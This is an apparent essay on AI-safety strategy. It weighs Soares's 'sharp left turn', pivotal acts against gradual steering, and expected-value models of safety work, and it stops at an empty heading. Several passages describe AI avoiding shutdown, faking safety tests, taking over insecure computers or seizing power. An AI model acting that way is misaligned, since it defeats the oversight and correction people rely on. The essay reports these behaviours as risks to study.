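He expects an AI's abilities to generalise better than the goals its developers intended, because the world corrects mistakes about facts. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing comparable pulls an AI towards those goals. An AI with almost any goal also has reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve little once it is off. The turn does not require the AI to improve itself, since humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

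If Soares is right, much of the practice developers get on weaker systems will be misleading. Step-by-step safety work would produce good results until the sharp turn and then fail all at once. He also expects that, without a pivotal act, humanity will accidentally destroy itself within a few years of the first AGI.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review by the researcher Steven Byrnes, explains the leap in ability differently. Lasting progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. Byrnes argues that critics such as Quintin Pope look mainly at how humans pass ideas on and neglect the other two steps. Humans can often tell whether an idea makes sense even when nobody can check it for them. In mathematics, a computer program can check a proof perfectly. An AI's proof of a famous theorem is therefore weaker evidence that the AI could make similar progress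 in military strategy or law, where no such program exists.

Byrnes also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than ability. He traces part of the disagreement to different expectations about how much an AI will learn by itself and how much humans will supervise it. That seems a better question than whether evolution is a good analogy, because developers can partly choose the answer.

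It is hard to know what evidence would count against Soares's forecast before it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he could not specify those levels in advance. He admits that, inconveniently, sceptics of his theory will probably remain sceptical until the end. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* objects that no sudden leap in ability has arrived, although developers already use AI heavily in AI research. One commenter there replied that ability could grow at a constant rate while the danger stays near zero for many versions and then climbs steeply. In the commenter's example, one version passes its safety tests honestly and the next learns to fake them. That scenario is possible, but it lacks the sudden leap in ability that was half of Soares's forecast.

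### Are the expected jumps suspiciously alike?

Kulveit noticed that Bensinger expected three sudden changes: a new kind of system would appear, individual systems would jump in ability, and humanity would be saved, if at all, by a "sharp right turn". Kulveit thought that people at MIRI held these beliefs together more often than the arguments for each would explain. As in his essay, he suspected a shared intuition behind them, though he added that this did not make the arguments wrong.

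Bensinger answered that he needed only two ordinary beliefs, that AGI is an invention and that general intelligence is powerful. Inventions start working at particular times. In his view, if AGI is also powerful, people will have to act quickly or die, so a pivotal act is needed even without any further assumption of discontinuity.

His answer explains why someone who expects a new kind of system would also expect a jump in ability. But expecting a pivotal act to end the danger also requires believing that a single actor could do so quickly, and that slower preparation by many others would not have been enough. Bensinger did say that there are quick ways to end the danger, but that is a claim about what people can do with a powerful technology, and someone could reject it while agreeing with everything he said about AGI. Kulveit's suspicion is strongest on this point.

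Neither man showed that the other's beliefs came from temperament. By the end, Kulveit gave pivotal acts, planned as such, a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved. Bensinger suggested that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously. Neither side would give up much by doing so if both estimates are honest, since even a 2% chance of saving everyone deserves some attention.

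In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published the same month, Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky without discussing a general prior about jumps. He wrote that no particular act needs to be pivotal. Aligned AIs could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and consume the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs have already repaired most of the world's insecure software, a misaligned one will find fewer computers to take over.

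Christiano also doubted that a pivotal act would stay limited. A company with enough power to restrict everybody's computers could impose any other policy it liked, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He gave ordinary political influence a much better chance of achieving such restrictions than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving, but agreed that success would be historically unusual.

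In the same essay, Christiano accepts that AI might seize power in an abrupt coup, and that the world could become unrecognisable within years or even months of AI's first large effects. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to the slow takeoff he once predicted.

One reader of Christiano's essay liked the idea of improving safety a little at a time, but asked whether small acts could ever add up if takeoff is hard. They can if people carry them out before the takeoff starts. Acts that depend on a response during the takeoff, such as showing legislators a dangerous system and waiting for a law, would come too late.

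### How societies change course

The critic who brought up nuclear plants also challenged defenders of the term "pivotal act" to name one from the past three billion years. A defender replied that a lack of examples proves very little, because AGI is a new kind of event with its own causes and effects. The defender argued that we shouldn't expect AGI to turn out well without heroes just because heroes have been rare.

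The reply is right about AGI, but the governments, companies and voters who will have to respond to it are not new. Their history is relevant to whether one actor, or many together, could redirect them. The challenge is also weak because nobody can tell what will matter in a billion years. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction, which may have prevented a nuclear war. Yet both countries kept their missiles, so in Arbital's terms the deck still held dangerous cards, and another false alarm could have ended differently.

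Changes in public spending are easier to study. In the 1960s, political scientists such as Aaron Wildavsky described how officials set budgets by starting from last year's figure and adjusting it slightly. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a different account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that politicians can attend to only a few problems at once, so they leave most policies to small groups of specialists, who change them very little. When a problem attracts wide attention, policy can change very fast.

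Jones, Baumgartner and James True tested this in a 1998 study of American federal budgets from 1947 to 1995. They collected the yearly percentage changes in dozens of spending categories and examined their distribution. If many small, independent influences determined each change, the sizes should roughly follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, only about one change in 16,000 is more than four standard deviations from the average, so a few thousand changes would probably include none. The actual distribution had a much taller peak near zero and much longer tails, meaning that tiny and very large changes were more common than on a bell curve and moderate ones were rarer.

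A forecaster who expects small steps will therefore be right in most years and badly wrong in a few important ones. But the budget figures don't show what caused the large changes. A war can double a budget within a year, and so can decades of campaigning once Congress takes notice. Percentages can also overstate a change's importance, because a small programme may double without affecting much else.

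An experiment can control the cause. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned people to groups in which every member could interact with every other. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the ten groups had 20 members each, who earned money by agreeing on a linguistic norm. Once a group had settled on a norm, confederates of the researchers began to push for a different one. The confederates' share varied between groups. They failed when they made up less than 25% of a group, but at about 25% the group abruptly switched to the new norm.

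In a group of 20, 25% is five people. Four confederates would have no lasting effect, but adding a fifth who acts the same way could change the whole group.

The 25% figure will not carry over to AI policy. *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) reports that other estimates range from 10% to 40%, and that much smaller groups may sometimes be enough. Participants in the experiment also had little reason to prefer one norm to another as long as they agreed. An AI company that adopts an expensive safety rule may lose customers to a rival that does not, so a committed minority would probably need to be larger or to have legal backing.

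### How small acts can produce a burst

The experiment still shows that a sudden change need not have a large cause. Suppose 100 developers set the habits of the AI industry, and the rest will take safety seriously once 25 are committed to it. A programme permanently wins over two developers a year. After twelve years it has 24, and the industry behaves much as it did at the start. In the thirteenth year the programme passes 25, and the whole industry changes. Anyone who judged the programme by the industry's behaviour would have rated it a failure in each of the first twelve years, and an observer who arrived in the thirteenth might credit the whole change to the last two recruits.

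In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of a hundred people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have started. One person needs nobody else, one needs one other person, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon everyone is rioting. But if somebody who needs two others takes the place of the person who needs one, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, so the size of a riot doesn't show that something powerful started it.

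Whether change is sudden is therefore independent of how many actors bring it about. The examples below are imaginary.

| | One actor | Many actors |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden change | A company disables all its rivals' chips | A safety norm spreads abruptly after years of persuasion |
| Gradual change | A dominant chipmaker adds monitoring to each new generation of chips | States and companies build Critch's immune system part by part |

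People who argue about pivotal acts mostly compare the top left of this table with the bottom right. Critch objects to the left-hand column because he fears what a single powerful actor would do and how others would react. Kulveit doubts that the route to safety has to include a sudden major event. The top right should interest both of them, and Arbital's test works worst there. Each recruit in the thirteen-year programme would fail it, although together they changed the industry.

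Thresholds also have a drawback for people who prefer steering. If the programme had lost its funding in the twelfth year, its 24 recruits might have achieved almost nothing. Somebody who supports many small acts has to ask whether those acts are likely to reach the threshold, and whether anyone can estimate where it is. Counting committed developers each year would be more informative than waiting for a change in policy, but it would not show how many more are needed.

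Even a complete change of norms may not be enough. A convention about words works well if 95% of people follow it, because the rest do no harm, but if any single company can build an AI that kills everyone, humanity could go extinct even if 95% of companies follow a safety norm. The computing power needed to build a dangerous AI will probably keep falling, so the number of companies that must follow the norm will grow. This is a strong reason to want an act that stops everyone at once, but a much weaker one if careful developers can defend the world against careless ones. One participant in the debate suggested that this might be possible if well-coordinated groups controlled 90% of the computing power used for AI, since they could protect essential infrastructure and deny resources to whoever held the remaining 10%.

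## Calculating what an intervention is worth under each assumption

One participant in the argument over pivotal acts suspected that many of the differences between the two sides would disappear once somebody calculated the value of specific actions. That calculation needs a response curve, which gives the probability of a good outcome for each total amount of safety effort. A unit of effort could be a year's work by a small research team. Nobody has measured this curve for AI, so the numbers below are invented, but they show which beliefs change the answer.

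### A straight line and a hidden threshold

On the simplest curve, the probability of a good outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% over 200 units of effort. Each unit adds half a percentage point whatever anyone else does, so small acts add up, as people who favour steering hope. Ten units, for example, add five points.

Suppose instead that safety is guaranteed if total effort reaches a threshold, and that any less achieves nothing. The threshold is unknown but equally likely to be any whole number of units from 1 to 200. If other people supply 120 units, one more changes the outcome only if the threshold is 121, which has a 1-in-200 chance. The extra unit is therefore worth half a percentage point, the same as before.

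Small acts keep their full expected value even though success now comes in a single jump. For a planner who doesn't know where the jump is, n units reach the threshold with probability n/200, so expected value rises with n along the same straight line as before.

The philosopher Kagan (2011) uses this reasoning in *Do I Make a Difference?* to argue against buying factory-farmed chicken. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing. But a shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the shop will sell that day has a 1-in-25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed. The crate size, T, doesn't matter, because a 1-in-T chance of causing an order for T chickens always has an expected effect of one chicken.

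Kagan also points out that if exactly 50 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the second crate by not buying. If 67 people buy one, nobody could have prevented that crate alone, not even the fiftieth customer.

The same is true of the imaginary programme that changes the AI industry once 25 developers are committed to safety. It recruits two developers a year, so it has 26 when the industry changes in the thirteenth year. No single recruit was necessary, because 25 would have remained. But losing any two would have delayed the change, so the last two recruits deserve no more credit than the first two.

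### A threshold out of reach

Kagan accepts that the argument fails if the shopper knows too much. Suppose the shopper knows for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. The shopper's purchase would be the 67th, which would not affect the butcher's orders because 67 is not a multiple of 25.

Similarly, if people know that AI safety requires 1,000 units of effort and that the world will supply at most 200, another unit is worth nothing, and so are all 200 together. As *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues, the strongest reasons for one person not to bother are equally reasons for the whole group not to bother. The group should do something else, such as recruiting enough people to supply the other 800 units or finding a method that needs fewer.

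The result depends on the planner being certain, though. A planner might be 90% sure that the threshold is at 1,000 units and give a 10% chance that it is somewhere from 1 to 200. Each unit then has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being decisive. That is a tenth of its earlier value, which may still be a great deal if human survival is at stake.

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people often know enough to defeat Kagan's argument. In his example, a man called Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's shortcut would give each buyer a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, or one shirt on average. But sales have never come close to 18,000, so the chance of selling exactly 18,001 is far below 1 in 5,000.

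How far the average effect falls below one shirt depends on how often sales surprise people. If monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500, buying a shirt causes Richard to print less than a ten-millionth of an extra shirt on average. If there is also a 1% chance that a celebrity wears one and sales land anywhere from 10,000 to 30,000, the average effect rises to 0.0025 shirts, about 40,000 times as much.

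When the threshold is far away, almost all the value of a small act comes from rare surprises, such as a surge of support for AI safety. A planner who uses past politics to rule out such a surge is probably too confident, because American federal budgets had many more large changes than a bell curve predicts.

Budolfson argues that real supply chains have reliable buffers, such as selling unsold meat for dog food, which absorb the effect of any one purchase. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that a buffer moves the thresholds further apart but does not remove them. Each purchase is then less likely to cross one, but a crossing should have a larger effect. A shopper who knows that a buffer exists still knows very little about where the next threshold is. Hedden agrees with Budolfson that an act's expected effect usually shrinks as people learn more about the thresholds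 and what everyone else will do. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much people know.

People estimating what an AI safety intervention is worth have very little knowledge to work from. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* calls the difficulty of alignment a major crux. If alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, the case for spending far more on it is strong. Clear evidence that it is close to impossible would instead be a reason to enforce a pause.

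Comparisons with other problems give an enormous range for how much work alignment might take. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that reaching the Moon took about 3.5 million person-years, spread over 69 years. Mathematicians have spent perhaps 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. That problem is still open after 55 years, and nobody knows how much more work it needs.

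Suppose a planner thinks alignment needs somewhere between 1,000 and 10 million person-years, and gives each tenfold step in that range the same probability. Doubling the total effort has about a 7.5% chance of reaching the amount needed. One more person-year has a chance of about 1 in 9,200 if the total so far is 1,000, but only about 1 in 920,000 if it is 100,000. Small acts keep some value under this much uncertainty, but they are worth far more when little work has been done.

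### S-shaped curves and log odds

Most planners have some idea of where the threshold is without being sure. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds a threshold T, and that quality equals an average m plus some luck. If the luck follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, then in suitable units the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − T)))

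This is the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for test scores. It is nearly flat when success is very unlikely or almost certain, and steepest when the probability of success is 50%. The log odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), are m − T. A project that raises m by 0.02 therefore raises the log odds by 0.02, wherever the threshold is. Christiano gave a version of this argument in 2022.

The table shows what such projects achieve from three starting points.

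| Chance of success at the start | Gain from one act | After 50 acts | After 100 acts | After 200 acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 points | 5% | 13% | 53% |
| 20% | 0.3 points | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 73% | 88% | 98% |

One act adds 0.5 points for an optimist who starts at 50%, about thirteen times the 0.04 points it adds for a pessimist who starts at 2%. Multiplying the pessimist's figure by a hundred gives 4 points, but a hundred acts add 11, because each act makes the next one more valuable and the hundredth adds more than 0.2 points. The same multiplication overestimates the total for the optimist, giving 50 points when the acts add only 38, because they reach the flat upper part of the curve.

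This makes it harder for a pessimist to justify small acts one at a time. A funder considering a single grant sees a gain of 0.04 percentage points and may reasonably prefer something else. The same funder might back a programme of 200 such grants, which raises the chance of success from 2% to 53%.

In April 2022, Yudkowsky proposed that people judge their efforts by how much they raise the log odds of human survival. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts that goal, at least for the sake of argument, but argues that his slogan "dying with dignity" is demotivating. (In card games, outs are the cards that could still win the game for a losing player.) Yudkowsky thought survival was so unlikely that even doubling the chance would, after rounding, take it "from 0% to 0%". People find it hard to work for a gain that small, but on a log scale, doubling the odds is the same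 size of gain at 0.1% as at 10%.

Log odds also let people with very different forecasts agree about progress. One reader compared alignment to a combination lock with an unknown number of dials. Learning the first digit makes the chance of guessing the whole combination ten times higher, whether the lock has three dials or ten.

Christiano disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's empirical claims but liked this way of counting. He imagined a great success in alignment research that led him to cut his estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky to cut his from 99% to 98%. The probability of survival rises by ten percentage points for Christiano and one for Yudkowsky, but the odds of survival roughly double for both, from 4:1 to 9:1 for Christiano and from 1:99 to 2:98 for Yudkowsky. They could therefore agree on how much the research had helped while disagreeing about whether humanity would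 survive.

They would still disagree about what the research was worth. If opening the lock wins $1 million and there is time for only one guess, learning the first digit is worth $9,000 on a three-dial lock and less than a tenth of a cent on a ten-dial one. Someone choosing between working on alignment and doing something else entirely therefore needs the probabilities, even though log odds are a good measure of progress.

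Another reader showed that maximising average log odds can lead to the wrong choice. For example, suppose one policy gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give it a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second policy gives a better overall chance, 0.55%, but its average log odds correspond to only about 0.32%, so someone maximising log odds would choose the first. They might also avoid learning the true odds, because bad news would lower the average by more than good news would raise it.

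Yudkowsky answered that people should maximise the log odds of survival only in the short term, while their chances are low and they expect many more opportunities to improve them. He compared this to a gambler who bets a fraction of their money each time so that they can keep betting. He agreed that in the long term people should maximise the probability of survival itself.

### Gambling when the outlook is bad

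Kulveit thought that people who are nearly sure of doom would be more willing to take risks. A simple gamble shows how strong the effect is. Suppose an act has a 10% chance of raising the probability of a good outcome to 90%. If it fails, it halves whatever chance humanity had before, perhaps because it starts a conflict between countries. If the original chance was p, the new one is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × p/2 = 0.09 + 0.45p

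| Chance without the gamble | Chance with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.9% | +7.9 |
| 10% | 13.5% | +3.5 |
| 16.4% | 16.4% | 0 |
| 50% | 31.5% | −18.5 |
| 90% | 49.5% | −40.5 |

The gamble multiplies a pessimist's chance of survival by five and cuts an optimist's by more than a third. It breaks even for someone who starts at about 16%. The results differ because failure halves the chance of survival, which is a loss of one percentage point for a pessimist who starts at 2% and 25 points for an optimist who starts at 50%. Two people can therefore agree on what the act would do and still disagree about whether anyone should attempt it.

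Estimates of the baseline can change a great deal. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If a good outcome simply means survival, the gamble was a bad idea under either estimate, but it would have reduced the chance of survival by about 20 percentage points under the first and more than 40 under the second.

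The pessimist's case is also easy to overstate. If the gamble has only a 1% chance of working, it lowers a 2% chance of survival to 1.9%. The 10% and the 2% are also linked. Someone who gives humanity a 2% chance presumably thinks that alignment is very hard and that institutions handle crises badly, which are both reasons to expect a desperate plan to fail too.

Yudkowsky, who puts humanity's baseline odds lower than almost anyone else does, warned against gambles of this kind. A defender of his essay wrote that most people misjudge how such acts affect those odds, and often whether they help at all.

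Mistakes are more dangerous when many groups can gamble independently. Suppose the true chance of a good outcome is 50% and ten groups can attempt the act. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly estimating the baseline at below 16%. If their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one group will go ahead, even though the other nine may have judged the situation well.

In this calculation, Bensinger's objection that a pivotal act is a key and not a gamble is a claim about why the baseline chance of survival is low. If there is a 95% chance that humanity needs the key to survive, and a 60% chance that it survives if it doesn't need the key, its chance of surviving without the key is 3%. By the same formula as before, trying the key raises that chance to about 10%.

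The objection does change which other acts are worth attempting. Somebody with nothing to lose might welcome any wild plan, but if only the key works, they gain nothing from a plan that doesn't provide it. A hundred small improvements take the pessimist from 2% to 13% on an S-shaped curve, but they achieve almost nothing if only the key works, unless they help somebody make or use it.

Small acts that do help prepare a pivotal act can be very valuable. At a baseline of 2%, raising the gamble's chance of working from 10% to 11% adds 0.9 percentage points, more than twenty times as much as the first small act in the earlier table. So even someone who is sure that humanity needs a pivotal act has good reason to support modest, careful work on preparing it.

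Baseline risk also affects the value of ordinary safety work. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes (2020) considers a world with the same chance p of extinction every year. Its expected survival time is 1/p years, so permanently halving the risk adds another 1/p years. That is two years if the yearly risk is 50%, but a hundred years if it is 1%. By this measure, an optimist should value the same proportional cut in risk more highly than a pessimist should.

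### Chains and parallel attempts

The complicated plans that worried Bensinger succeed only if every step works. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of working, it succeeds only about 35% of the time.

Many small acts can also work in parallel, so that one success is enough. If ten independent attempts each have only a 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. This plan is almost twice as likely to work as the chain, even though each attempt is far less reliable than a step in the chain.

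Both figures assume that the steps or attempts succeed or fail independently, which is rarely true when people are working on the same problem. At the other extreme, a shared cause makes them all succeed or all fail together. The middle column below assumes that these two cases are equally likely.

| | Independent | Half and half | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 90%, all required | 35% | 62% | 90% |
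| Ten attempts at 10%, one sufficient | 65% | 38% | 10% |

Correlation makes a chain of required steps more likely to succeed, but it makes it less likely that at least one of several parallel attempts will. If a treaty needs ten governments to agree and one good negotiator can persuade them all, the ten agreements are really a single step. But ten research projects that all rely on the same false idea will fail together, so they are no better than one attempt.

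Beliefs about continuity can have a large effect on what an intervention is worth. Suppose ten alignment methods all depend on learning from intermediate systems. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that a sharp left turn will make all of them useless, and that otherwise each has an independent 20% chance of being good enough. Each method then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 45%, compared with 65% if the methods succeeded or failed independently. An eleventh method of the same kind would add about one percentage point. A method with the same 10% chance that did not depend on intermediate systems would add more than five.

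Defences can work in parallel too. Howes describes a model in which a disaster kills everyone only if it starts, spreads and then kills the last survivors. If the probabilities of these stages are 50%, 40% and 10%, the chance of extinction is 2%. Halving any one of them would halve that chance, and so would five small acts that each cut one of the probabilities by 13%, whichever stages they worked on.

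Humanity must survive every kind of disaster, though, so the chances of surviving each independent danger multiply. If AI and engineered diseases each have an independent 20% chance of causing extinction, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving both. Eliminating the danger from AI would raise that to 80%, a gain of 16 percentage points rather than 20.

This doesn't favour either pivotal acts or steering in general. A pivotal act can require a long series of steps that must all succeed, and a treaty that every country must sign fails if one refuses. It is more useful to compare plans by how many of their parts can fail before the whole plan does.

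### Which beliefs drive the disagreement

Suppose that the gamble costs as much as a hundred of the small acts on the S-shaped curve. From a baseline of 50%, the small acts raise the chance of success to 88%, while the gamble lowers it to 31.5%. From a baseline of 2%, the small acts still win, by 13% to 9.9%, but the gamble would win if the same money bought 84 small acts or fewer. If small acts are worth nothing because the threshold is out of reach, the gamble wins at any baseline below 16%.

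The baseline therefore greatly affects the verdict, but so do how far away the threshold might be, how many small acts people can carry out, and how likely the bold act is to work or do harm. Correlation matters most when a plan relies on many similar efforts.

The value of a pause depends on how likely humanity is to survive without one. A commenter on *The problem* asked whether it is more valuable to raise the odds of survival in worlds with only a three-year window or to steer towards worlds with a pause. Suppose that humanity has a 60% chance of surviving if there is a pause. Each percentage point added to the probability of a pause should then be worth 0.55 percentage points of survival to someone who puts the chance of surviving without a pause at 5%, but only 0.1 to someone who puts it at 50%.

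Takeoff speed can change the inputs to these formulas, though it isn't a variable in them. A fast takeoff leaves less time for small acts and may cause many safety methods to fail at once. But a person can expect a fast takeoff and still be optimistic, for example because they think alignment is easy.

People can also expect a smooth takeoff and still be very pessimistic. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that there is no safe way of "muddling through" without perfect safeguards. A constant 2% yearly risk of catastrophe would leave a 36% chance of surviving fifty years, however gradually AI improved. Halving the yearly risk would raise that to about 61%, a large gain from steering but still far from safety.

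People who favour steering are prone to these errors:

- They value an act at the average effect of all such acts, even when they have good evidence that the total will fall far short of what is needed.
- They count projects that share an assumption as if they were independent attempts.
- They infer from smooth progress in AI that safety will rise smoothly with effort.

People who favour a decisive act tend to make different ones:

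- They dismiss an act because it probably won't be decisive, without multiplying its small chance by the size of what is at stake.
- They judge ordinary efforts harshly and their own bold plan generously, although the same obstacles may stand in the way of both.
- They count a pivotal act as one step. If a company has to build a powerful AI, align it, keep it from thieves, carry out the act and then give up its power, and each step has an independent 80% chance, the plan works about a third of the time.
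- They assume a lucky break because their plan needs one, and then assume another. Three such assumptions, each with an independent 10% chance of being true, leave a plan that can work in only one world in a thousand.

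## Choosing a plan without knowing which assumption is true

Funders, companies and governments have to choose what to work on before anyone settles the dispute about continuity. The confidence they need in one view before changing plans depends on how much each plan gains if its assumption is right and loses if it is wrong.

### Two plans and two worlds

Suppose that humanity's course will change either smoothly, through many acts that add up, or in one sharp turn. A planner can spend the budget on steering or on preparing a decisive act. Steering raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points if change is smooth, but by only 1 if it is sharp, because most of the small acts come too late. Preparing a decisive act adds 8 points if change is sharp. If change is smooth it costs 5, because it alarms rivals for nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

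If q is the probability of a sharp turn, the average gains are

steering: 10(1 − q) + q = 10 − 9q

preparing a decisive act: 8q − 5(1 − q) = 13q − 5

The two are equal when q = 15/22, or about 68%. The planner should steer if q is lower and prepare the act if q is higher.

If each plan's effect is proportional to the money spent on it, splitting the budget never does better on average than spending it all on the better plan, but it makes the result more predictable. A planner who puts 41% of the budget into the decisive act gains 3.9 points in either world, which may appeal to someone who doesn't trust any estimate of q.

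The first half of a budget usually does more than half of the good, because people fund the best projects first. The third row of the table shows the result if half the budget buys 70% of either plan's gains and half-sized preparations do half the harm. The last row shows the result if steering also loses half its value once other people learn of the preparations.

| Plan | Smooth | Sharp | Average at q = 20% | At 50% | At 68% | At 90% |
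|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +10 | +1 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Decisive act | −5 | +8 | −2.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Half on each | +4.5 | +6.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Half on each, with interference | +1 | +6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

Without interference, the mixture is the best plan for anyone whose q is between 51% and 85%. With interference, that range shrinks to between 65% and 75%. Whether to mix therefore depends mostly on whether the plans share work. Protecting AI models from theft helps both plans, as does giving governments a way to shut down a data centre in an emergency. But a secret project to disable rivals' chips would make it much harder to persuade those rivals to sign a treaty.

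Forecasters disagree a lot about how likely a sudden change in AI is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. But they agreed on more than their host had expected, including that the world needs a sensible plan and that antagonising China is a mistake if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

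Their percentages are probabilities of an explosion in AI, while q is the probability of a sharp turn in humanity's course, and either could happen without the other. Suppose a sharp turn has an 80% chance if there is an explosion and a 20% chance if there is not. Erdil's 20% then gives a q of 32%, and q passes 68% only for someone who gives an explosion more than an 80% chance. Two people could therefore disagree as much as Erdil and Kokotajlo and still choose the same plan.

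The break-even point also depends on the invented numbers. If steering still gains 4 points in the sharp world, perhaps because people finish much of the work beforehand, the planner should steer if q is below 79%. If preparing the act does no harm in the smooth world, the break-even point is 59%.

A planner near the break-even point should spend resources on finding out which assumption is true. Knowing this would let the planner choose the right plan every time, for an average gain of 8.6 points when q is 68%. That is 4.8 points more than the planner would gain by choosing without knowing, so the knowledge adds more than either plan does without it, provided it arrives in time to use.

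### Talking about a decisive act and intending one

Bensinger wanted people to be free to discuss pivotal acts even if there was only a 10% chance that humanity would need one. At a q of 10%, preparing such an act loses 3.7 points on average, while steering gains 9.1. But discussion does far less harm than preparation. If it gives people a 50% chance of switching plans in time when they turn out to need the act, it adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 7 = 0.35 points on average, because switching gains 7 points over steering. Discussion is then worthwhile if it does less than about 0.39 points of harm in the other 90% of cases, which is 8% of the harm that real preparation does.

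Critch worried that intending a decisive act does harm even if nobody carries it out. The two positions are compatible if talking about such an act does much less harm than intending it. A paper on how governments could shut down a rogue data centre probably stays well under the 8%, but a company that asks job applicants whether they would sabotage a rival probably does not, even if it never orders any sabotage.

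If Critch is right that such intentions make rivals race, the simple calculation overstates the value of the decisive act, because it treats q as fixed. Suppose that, without either plan, humanity has a 70% chance of a good outcome in the smooth world and a 30% chance in the sharp one, and that q starts at 50%. If preparing the act raises q to 60%, the plan that gained 1.5 points now loses 1.2. Lowering q from 50% to 40% would add 4 points even if nobody carried out either plan.

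### A gradualist who wants a pause

Christiano spent years arguing that AI would improve gradually. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a severe risk of AI taking over within six to twelve months. In the interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. (Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking as a private citizen.)

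Christiano's reasoning begins with the automation of AI research, which could quickly increase the amount and quality of the work that goes into the next system. He thinks developers would probably lose control of what they were building at some point in a rapid intelligence explosion. They might notice and want to stop, but stopping would be risky by then. Security at the leading companies is too weak to protect a very powerful model, so somebody might steal it or leak the techniques for building it while its developers held it back. Christiano also doubts that companies assess risk well enough to learn in time that something is going wrong.

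He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*: "I think they should stop that right now." Stealing today's best model would already give a thief something dangerous, but a theft in the middle of an intelligence explosion may provide the means to overthrow a government.

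In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. But Christiano now sees very little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". He can still believe that AI progress is continuous and ask for an abrupt change of policy, because the case for a pause rests on speed, weak security and slow institutions, none of which requires AI to skip a level of ability.

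Other people would save a pause for later, when AI can do more of the safety research. One commenter in an earlier debate guessed that waiting might make a pause ten times as useful. If so, and if the downsides are the same, the later pause is better unless it is less than a tenth as likely as the earlier one to happen and hold. Christiano's point about theft is a reason to think its chances could be very low. There could also be two pauses, and the first might build the habits and monitoring that the second would need.

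Christiano agrees that AI's help will be important. He thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AIs will find a way during the intelligence explosion. He plans to have safeguards in place before they start that work.

The more harm an unnecessary pause would do, the surer a person must be that a pause is needed before supporting one. Katja Grace, who led the study of past discontinuities, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that stopping dangerous AI too little is far worse than stopping it too much. She also thinks a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. Suppose a necessary pause gains 30 points. If an unnecessary one loses 2, a pause is worthwhile once the chance of needing it passes about 6%. If an unnecessary one loses 10, perhaps because a less careful rival takes the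 lead, the threshold is 25%. Someone who accepts Christiano's 10% could therefore support or oppose a pause, depending on how much harm they expect an unnecessary one to do.

### A catastrophe with no turn

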